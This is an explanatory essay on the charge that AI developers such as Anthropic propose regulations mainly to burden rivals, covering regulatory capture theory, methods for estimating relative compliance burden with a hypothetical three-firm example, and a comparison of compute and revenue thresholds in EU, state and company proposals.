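# Do the rules AI developers propose bind the developers themselves or mainly their rivals?

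## The charge that AI developers want rules to hold back their rivals

Several companies that build general-purpose AI have asked governments to regulate it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with proposals, and describes the one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026 as more detailed than theirs. Critics reply that the companies want rules their competitors will struggle to meet. They call this regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Part of this dispute can be checked by comparing how much a proposed rule would burden the developer proposing it with how much it would burden everyone else.

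### The companies and the terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States these are chiefly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Anthropic draws most of the accusations, and it has grown very quickly. Quartz reported revenue of $10 billion in 2025 and a run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion by May 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale on record according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Week's *Anthropic* reports 5,300 employees and a valuation of $1 trillion, while Hot Air, a conservative site, puts the valuation closer to $1.5 trillion.

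That makes Anthropic enormous compared with a startup, but not compared with every competitor. In a September 2026 Townhall column, the commentator Erick Erickson put Meta's profit for the previous year at over $60 billion and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. Chinese laboratories compete on price. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese models like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as little as a thirtieth of what American ones do. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality.

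Many bills on AI apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. They measure the computation this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

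An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. One common modification is fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a particular purpose. A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and customers pay to use it. A system card reports how the developer tested a particular model and what risks it found. A safety framework is a standing document on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

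### The accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

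On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic inflated them beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda behind the inflation. By August 2026 he was objecting to a testing body backed by Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory. It would be modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices, which are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and China would win.

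In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices. Sacks replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

Erickson's column, which quotes that reply, sets out the argument more fully than Sacks did. Audits are a fixed cost. A hypothetical audit at $5 million would take about 0.01% of Anthropic's run rate in May, and half the yearly revenue of a startup that sells $10 million worth of software. Legal liability for harm, by contrast, grows with what a product does and how many people use it, so it would fall hardest on the biggest sellers, and Erickson noticed that Amodei's September essay had nothing on liability. If Congress then created an approval process keyed to model size, Anthropic would clear it and startups would not. Erickson thought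 Meta the competitor most exposed, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months and would catch up unless Washington intervened. He also had a precedent. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in forty years. (Erickson disclosed that Claude wrote the column at his request, with only a few edits of his own. The argument has to stand without its author either way.)

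Others emphasize political power. Joe Lonsdale, a founder of the software company Palantir, told a Reuters event in September that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* notes that he is a proud investor in Anthropic. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for thinking no rules are necessary, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide them. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

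Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress for compulsory testing, resident evaluators and a legal limit on the speed at which AI may improve itself. It revived the charge, this time with a draft bill as new evidence. Sacks had been complaining since mid-October about the bill, which was then circulating in Congress and which he attributed to Anthropic. The draft set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's leading models take. In a post reproduced in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he wrote that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The "presumably" marks this as an inference about how the draft would work. In his October post, preserved in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that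 some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they reached only true frontier companies, so his objection to those ideas is about where the threshold falls.

Critics of the November essay differ on which rivals the rules would hurt. Sacks is concerned about startups, as is Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories shut others out. OhmyNews points to Google, whose new Gemini 4 models had begun to overtake Claude when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. An X user quoted by Hot Air made the same point by joking that Anthropic misses its own schedule by six weeks and then wants a law that makes competitors wait. Hot Air itself expects the rules to drive non-Western models out of the market, yet it also complains that they would bind only American laboratories. Those two complaints are hard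 to reconcile without some further measure, such as a ban on the foreign models. Evidence that a rule burdens startups would be little help in judging whether it burdens Google, or the reverse.

### The developers' answer

Amodei cites competition as the reason a company that believes in these precautions would still want them written into law. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, a delay he called very substantial in a field where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that holds back alone bears the full competitive disadvantage, while the public remains exposed to any company that does not hold back. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports his argument that a single firm abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger everyone.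 He therefore warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

Anthropic used to ask for less. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) marked the change. He explained there that safety advocates had confined themselves to transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection because nothing more seemed possible. In the accompanying policy framework of the same name, Anthropic said transparency was no longer sufficient. According to The Decoder, its demands included a published safety framework, system cards for high-risk models, a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Amodei still thinks a developer can influence its rivals to some extent by example. He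 writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates start citing them as the reason they turned those competitors down. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom very real.

Amodei responded to the complaint about small companies in November, writing that hindering them was never the intent and that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly favored regulation that spares young companies that do not work at the frontier.

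The developers need both replies to answer the charge. The argument from defection justifies a rule for every company able to do the dangerous thing, but it gives no reason to burden a company that cannot. If a bill covers companies well below the frontier, its sponsors need another justification, such as a belief that smaller models are dangerous too. The exemption for small firms does not help Google or Meta, which are plainly large enough to be covered, so for those rivals the developers have only the argument from defection.

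Erickson's point about liability has weakened since he made it. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that new rules should leave existing liability intact and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's proposal would preserve the liability Anthropic already faces but not add to it.

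Where a company's public argument and its draft legislation differ, the draft is the better evidence of what the company is asking for. The same essay opposes broad preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Yet the leaked Anthropic draft would have preempted so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure whether it was better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz favours strict regulation of frontier models, so he had no reason to look for a scheme against startups.

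### Two theories behind the charge

The classic version of this charge comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for ...". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this sentence as the seminal statement of regulatory capture. Capture can happen without bribery. When a rule favours an industry, a few firms gain a lot, so they organise and lobby the relevant committees. Each member of the public loses very little, so hardly anyone organises against the rule, and firms that do not exist yet cannot lobby.

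With AI, officials often lack the knowledge to write the rules without help from the companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant that governments often do not know what questions to ask, and concluded that they need industry more than ever. Someone who follows Stigler would agree that governments lack this knowledge but would find their reliance on industry alarming.

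Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why such rules can also attract honest supporters, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when legal sales stopped. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to new statutes, applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical on either side. It also suggests that companies join in because they expect harsher rules if they stay away.

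With AI, the same people can play both parts. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by The Week, Anthropic's employees genuinely think they know what is best for the world, and nearly all of them are now millionaires through the company's shares.

Both theories explain how a self-serving rule can come about, but they are not much help in recognising one. A developer will support a rule that protects it from competition, but it may also support a good rule that it finds tolerable, and its lobbying looks the same in both cases. The distribution of costs can differ, so it makes sense to examine the charge rule by rule. This is complicated by the possibility that a rule may cost its proposer a substantial amount of money and still leave it better off if competitors lose more.

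### Costs, motives and dangers

Who bears the cost of a rule does not show whether the developer proposing it is sincere. A company can believe its warnings and still propose rules that suit it, perhaps without noticing, because the precautions it finds reasonable are likely to be the ones it already takes. A cynical company could also back an expensive rule for the sake of its reputation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that his company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Sacks also argues from motive, in a way that does not depend on compliance costs. He says that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he truly believes that frontier AI could end humanity.

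The costs also aren't evidence of how dangerous the technology is. A rule could prevent a catastrophe, or fail to, whether it protects incumbents or burdens every company equally. Some of Amodei's critics think his proposals are too weak for every company, including Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by pointing to the bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Proof that Amodei's rules bind Anthropic as tightly as any other company would not win Casar over, because he wants to bar every company from building such a system.

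## How to work out who pays for a proposed rule

The claim that a rule "binds" the developer proposing it can mean three things: the rule legally covers the developer, so a regulator or court could penalise it for a breach; the rule changes what the developer does; or the rule costs the developer more than it costs its rivals. A rule can cover a company without changing its conduct or putting it at a disadvantage. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework. A developer that published one years ago has to obey the law but carries on as before, while a competitor without a framework has to hire people and write one.

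Much of the quarrel over Anthropic mixes up whom a rule covers with what it costs. Amodei replies that the regulation his company has supported applies mostly to frontier companies, which is a claim about coverage. Erickson's arithmetic about audits is about cost, so both men can be right.

### From the text of a rule to a number

The calculation has to start from the exact text of the bill, because summaries usually leave out the definitions, exemptions and starting dates that determine who pays. For instance, Sacks complained about one number and the treatment of fine-tuned models in the draft he attributed to Anthropic.

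An analyst can use the rule's text to list the firms it covers now and those it will cover later. The list can grow even if the rule is never amended. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover far more models as the technology advances, and will eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

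The analyst then has to forecast what each firm would do without the rule. American agencies make the same kind of forecast for their own regulations. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing costs and benefits, encourages them to use a "no-action" baseline, meaning a projection of the world without the regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that this projection should allow for changes in the market and for how far firms comply with existing regulations. (The budget office revised the circular in 2023 and returned to the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the 2003 text contains this advice too.)

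The forecast should cover the years in which the rule would apply. A developer that tests its models thoroughly today might cut the tests next year under competitive pressure. If so, a rule requiring those tests costs it the money the cuts would have saved. Amodei argues that companies cannot afford to be careful alone. The more seriously one takes that argument, the larger the burden one should expect a rule to place on the companies that are careful now.

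The added burden is the difference between what a firm spends with the rule and what it would spend without it. Dividing by revenue makes firms of different size comparable:

relative burden = (cost with the rule − cost without the rule) / revenue

All three figures are yearly, so the analyst spreads a one-off expense, such as new security equipment, over the years it will serve.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a similar measure to check whether its regulations hurt small businesses. It tells its rule-writers to express yearly compliance costs as a percentage of sales (EPA 2006). The agency thinks a comparison with profits would be more accurate in principle, but it lacks data on small firms' profits. A further difficulty with AI is that some developers, such as OpenAI, have no profits.

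Measuring a rule's cost as a share of revenue also has a drawback. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, so the cost of almost any AI rule looks tiny as a share of their total revenue. It looks much larger as a share of their AI revenue alone. Both figures are valid, so anyone comparing Anthropic with Google should give both.

EPA wants its staff to consider, before calculating anything, whether a small firm would face the same initial costs as a large one or costs in proportion to its size, whether it would have to hire outside professionals for work that a large company does in-house, and whether it could borrow the money. Erickson's audit calculation deals with initial costs, but it is incomplete because he divides the full price of an audit by revenue without subtracting what the company would have spent anyway. If Anthropic already pays for comparable audits, a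 rule requiring them adds even less to its costs than he calculated. His figure for the startup is relevant only if the rule covers the startup.

A large gap between firms' costs may also be unimportant. A startup could pay a hundred times the share of revenue that its biggest competitor pays and still pay too little to notice. EPA therefore warns against clearing a regulation solely by comparing small firms with large ones. It gives 1% and 3% of sales as examples of where a cost might become significant, but says there is no fixed threshold.

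Some burdens do not appear in a compliance budget. A waiting period postpones sales. A firm that cannot satisfy a rule may spend nothing on compliance but in practice lose its whole product. Companies that release open-weight models worry about this. Compulsory publication can give away secrets, and the developer with the best methods has the most to lose. An analyst can estimate the sales lost to a delay with some confidence, but the value of a secret is mostly guesswork, so it is better to describe that loss separately than to add an invented figure to the total.

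### An example with three firms

In a hypothetical market with three competing firms, a proposed rule would require every developer whose models exceed a compute threshold to run certain safety tests each year and pay an outside auditor to check them.

The leader has revenue of $50 billion a year, nearly all of it from its models. It already spends $190 million a year on tests and audits much like those the rule would require. The rule would raise this to $200 million, with most of the increase going to paperwork. The laggard has revenue of $100 billion, mainly from advertising. It spends $50 million on testing and would have to spend $250 million. The entrant has revenue of $20 million, spends $500,000 on testing, and trains models that fall below the threshold.

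The rule therefore adds $10 million to the leader's costs (0.02% of its revenue) and $200 million to the laggard's (0.2%). The entrant pays nothing. The rule covers the leader but barely changes what the leader does, while the laggard gives up ten times as large a share of its revenue. These figures give some support to the claim that the leader wants to handicap its large competitor, but none to the claim that it is trying to crush startups.

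If the legislature then lowers the threshold so that the rule covers the entrant, the entrant's yearly cost rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million. The entrant has fewer products to test than the leader, but auditors charge a minimum fee. The extra $2 million is 10% of the entrant's revenue, 500 times the leader's share. The leader's cost stays the same, so an analyst who looked only at what the proposer pays would miss the change.

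Finally, suppose that developers must also wait 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it, and that each firm releases one model a year. The wait costs each firm the extra sales the new model would have brought in that month. That is $600 million for the leader, $100 million for the laggard, whose customers mostly come for other things, and $1 million for the entrant.

| | Leader | Laggard | Entrant |
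|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $100 billion | $20 million |
| Added yearly cost of tests and audits, if covered | $10 million | $200 million | $2 million |
| Sales lost to a 30-day delay, if covered | $600 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Relative burden, entrant exempt, no delay | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Relative burden, entrant covered, no delay | 0.02% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Relative burden, entrant covered, with delay | 1.22% | 0.3% | 15% |

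The delay raises the leader's burden, as a share of revenue, from a tenth of the laggard's to about four times the laggard's. This assumes the leader would not have waited anyway. If it already spends a month testing each finished model before release, the waiting period costs it nothing and its burden drops back to 0.02%.

The percentages also depend on which revenue is used as the denominator. If the laggard's AI products bring in only $5 billion, the $200 million for tests and audits is 4% of its AI revenue. For the entrant, even 15% may understate the burden. Carpenter (2004) observed in *Protection without Capture*, a study of drug approval, that holding up a single product may cripple a startup, while an established company can more easily absorb the lost cash flow and investors' nervousness. These percentages don't show whether the leader ends up richer, because that also depends on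 how many customers it wins from the firms that pay more.

### The choice of comparison

The example compares the rule with no rule, which is reasonable if Congress would otherwise do nothing. But a developer may propose a rule because it expects a different one. Suppose that if the leader's original audit bill, without the delay, fails, Congress will pass a liability law whose cost to a firm grows with the use of its models. The liability law would cost the leader $1 billion a year and the laggard $300 million. Although the audit bill costs the leader a little compared with no rule, it saves the leader $990 million compared with the liability law, almost 2% of its revenue. It saves the laggard $100 million, or 0.1%.

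Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a general version of this problem in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. In his example, an industry persuades a regulator to weaken a standard, which then costs the industry billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than if it had not lobbied, but worse off than it would be with no regulation.

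A federal bill that preempts state laws also removes the cost of complying with them. The burden it adds is therefore the cost of the new federal duties minus the cost of the state duties it displaces. Under a draft that preempts as much as the leaked Anthropic one, even a company that the federal duties plainly cover could pay less than it would without the bill.

One can also compare the leader's bill with the one that independent experts with no stake in the industry would have written. If the experts would demand the same tests from the same firms because they think the danger calls for them, the two bills are identical. The laggard still pays ten times the leader's share of revenue, but only because it had been doing less, so the gap is no longer a sign of favouritism. If the experts would instead have exempted the entrant, or added a security measure that the leader also lacks, the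 leader's interests may have shaped its draft on those points. Nobody has the experts' text, so an analyst has to argue for what it would contain.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies facing an uncertain future to compare the alternatives with each of several baselines. It also advises them to count other proposed regulations as part of the baseline. Both pieces of advice apply here, because different questions need different baselines. A startup deciding whether it can survive a bill needs to compare the bill with no rule. Someone wondering why a developer is asking for the bill this year needs to compare it with what Congress might pass instead.

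### What it would take to prove capture

Economists used to infer regulatory capture from a rule's costs rather freely. Stigler recommended this approach, writing that since a policy's announced goals sometimes have nothing to do with its results, "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Kip Viscusi reasoned this way about the American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. This is very close to the charge against Anthropic, with safety tests in place of dust controls. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law would explain equally well why a regulation persists.

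Carpenter had already shown with a mathematical model that Stigler's method can find capture where there is none. In the model, a regulator watches a drug's trials for harm to patients and chooses when to approve it. Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting for more information is valuable, but patients want the drug. Large, established companies come out ahead even though no company has any political influence. The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so it can decide sooner about the next one, even if that company's safety record is below average. Larger companies also tend to be among the first to offer a drug for a disease, when pressure from patients is strongest.

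Looking for who benefits from a rule also risks circular reasoning. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner is virtually certain to find one.

Their own definition is much stricter. Capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interest. To prove it, an accuser should first offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that somebody else could show it to be mistaken. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from this model and toward what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither a motive nor a benefit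 to the industry is enough.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls this definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was also Erickson's precedent, as the American case that comes closest to meeting it. Even there, they consider it hard to prove that the airlines intended and caused the result. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases but think false accusations of capture are currently far more common.

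People disagree about which benchmark to use for AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, asked what regulation should achieve, and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts agreed on little else. Casar, who wants to outlaw the most powerful systems, and Sacks, who wants to keep startups free to compete, would both find that Anthropic's draft departs from the public interest, but in opposite directions. A 2015 article in Democracy Journal treats such disagreement as a normal part of living in a democracy. People disagree about the public interest on every other issue too, and they still manage to argue about it. Carpenter and Moss ask the accuser to state and defend a benchmark, not to get everyone to agree on it.

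Capture can also make rules weaker. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they list preemption as one way it might happen. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak or absent AI regulation more than excessive regulation that keeps competitors out. Most also did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though the interviews took place well before the current fight over federal legislation. Their fears are a good reason to examine the preemption clause in a developer's bill as closely as the compute threshold.

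People who allege regulatory capture have interests too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. Wei and colleagues noticed that some companies' accusations about AI also seem to serve those companies' interests. Such accusations may still be true, but the number of people making them is poor evidence that they are.

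Lobbying can be observed, but its influence is hard to measure directly because, as Coglianese notes, that requires estimating what officials would have done without it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written comments, which anyone can submit, on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI for signs that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, and the study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Anthropic allegedly took a different route that bypasses the comment system, drafting a bill and circulating it privately in Congress.

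By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a bill that has not passed cannot yet be a case of capture, because policy has not changed. Congress does not have to wait for proof of capture. If the figures show that startups would spend a tenth of their revenue on tests for dangers their models do not pose, a senator can decide where to set a threshold without evidence of anyone's intentions.

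## Thresholds that decide which developers are covered

Lawmakers who want to exempt small firms set a numerical threshold in the bill. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute covers a developer whose model took slightly more and exempts one whose model took slightly less, even if the two models are equally dangerous. Most American legislation adds a test based on the company's revenue or spending. Whether a startup has to comply then depends on where both thresholds are set and whether a developer must meet one or both to be covered.

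### How "and" and "or" change the list

A rule might apply to developers that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. It would exempt a startup that trains a model above the compute threshold but has little revenue, and a large software company that trains only small models. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover both. An added test can only narrow coverage if it is joined with "and", and only widen it if joined with "or".

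Anthropic's proposal uses both words. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer if

training compute > 10²⁵ FLOP, and (AI revenue > $500 million a year, or AI research and development > $1 billion a year).

The "or" means the threshold also covers a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold anything. Without it, such a laboratory could train the world's most capable model and stay exempt until it had customers.

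A threshold that covers more developers does not always burden them more. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train or costs more than $100 million in computation. A developer would want to be covered by this bill because it limits developers' liability for severe harms if they meet certain conditions, such as publishing a safety protocol.

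### The numbers in each text

The European Union's AI Act has the simplest test, with no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places heavier duties on its developer, who can try to rebut the presumption. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this threshold is a tenth of the usual American figure.

California set the American pattern in September 2025 with SB 53 (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Every frontier developer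 has some basic disclosure duties, but only large ones must write and follow a safety framework.

New York adopted the same two numbers when it amended its RAISE Act through a bill printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026). The original Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and more than $100 million on computation in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Switching from spending to revenue helped laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much.

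Illinois used both numbers again in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same figures in its analysis. The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A U.S. House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would exempt the smallest firms. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a revenue floor of $50 million for any frontier developer and the familiar $500 million for a large one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses spending on training instead of revenue.

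OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It asks Congress to build on the three state laws, require evaluations of the "most capable" systems and avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. If Congress adopted the state laws' definitions as well as their duties, the thresholds in OpenAI's plan would also be 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million, but the blueprint does not commit OpenAI to those figures.

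| Text | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | No test |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million gross revenue with affiliates, for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
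| ARI, August 2026 | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million on training AI models in the past year |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No number | No number |

All three state laws count the computing power used for later fine-tuning, as well as for the original training run, towards a model's total. That could matter to the startup Sacks worries about, which fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model. SB 53 seems to leave the startup out, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the startup itself has used only a small part of that power. Illinois dropped those words from its definition, so it is less clear whether the startup is covered there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as exempting companies that only use, host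 or build applications on other developers' models, but it is not clear that this exemption would include heavy fine-tuning.

### Ten developers under two of the tests

The thresholds clearly cover the largest American companies. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was many times SB 53's limit, and leading models now use about ten times its compute threshold. The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that the California thresholds at first captured only three models, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Google and Meta earn enough from advertising alone to pass a revenue test, although Anthropic's test counts only "AI-derived" revenue, and how much of Meta's advertising income fits that description is debatable. Meta's research budget would qualify it anyway. xAI would count as large under SB 53 even if it sold very little, because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue counts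 toward the limit.

It is harder to tell whether the thresholds cover the smaller and foreign developers. In the table below, "unknown" means that no confirmed figure for the firm's newest model shows whether the firm is covered.

| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53, fuller duties | Anthropic's June test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes |
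| Google | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Meta | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Yes, if its compute is high enough | Depends on compute and AI spending |
| Mistral | Unknown | Depends on compute and revenue | Depends on AI revenue and spending |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Depends on compute and revenue | Depends on all three figures |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Depends on compute and revenue | Depends on all three figures |
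| Cohere | Unknown | Depends on compute and revenue | Depends on all three figures |

Mistral, the French developer, probably passes Anthropic's compute test. The technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions lists it with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies working above 10²⁵ FLOP, although a vendor's list is weak evidence. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, would pass SB 53's revenue test on the revenue from its online shops alone. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count towards the total under SB 53, but it is unclear whether it would count under Anthropic's test. For Cohere, the Canadian maker of models for businesses, every relevant figure is uncertain.

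Compute figures are uncertain partly because of how they are estimated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by reviewing releases from companies known to own enough hardware. For lesser-known laboratories, it searched for test scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to exceed that amount. A high score is a reasonable clue, but it can mislead if a laboratory has found a way to train with less compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that Moonshot used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

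The state laws cover foreign developers too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. However, collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou could be difficult.

The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations matters most to well-funded companies behind the frontier. SB 53 exempts a developer that stays between those figures, whatever it earns, while Anthropic's test covers it if it meets the financial threshold. Mistral and Alibaba might be in this position. Anthropic is above both figures, so the choice affects its rivals' costs but not its own. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prefer the lower number. It also has a safety reason, because it expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. We can't tell from the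 threshold alone which reason mattered more.

Anthropic's financial threshold is in one respect more lenient than California's. A bank or carmaker that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would immediately be subject to SB 53's fuller duties, because the law counts revenue from its ordinary business. Anthropic's threshold would exempt it until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research.

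### Startups below the line

Erickson's startup, with $10 million in annual revenue, would not have to buy an audit under any of the American texts in the table. It would not even have the basic state duties unless it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, which few companies of that size could afford. Its large competitors would have to comply, so the rules would raise their costs but not the startup's. This would give the startup a relative advantage, though perhaps a tiny one, for as long as it stays small.

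The complaint about startups is stronger against a rule with only a compute test, such as the EU's. It might also be right about the leaked Anthropic draft. If that draft kept the money test Anthropic proposed in June, a startup fine-tuning an open-weight model would be exempt even if all the compute used to train the model counted toward the startup's total. If the draft dropped the money test, the complaint depends heavily on Sacks's inference about fine-tuning.

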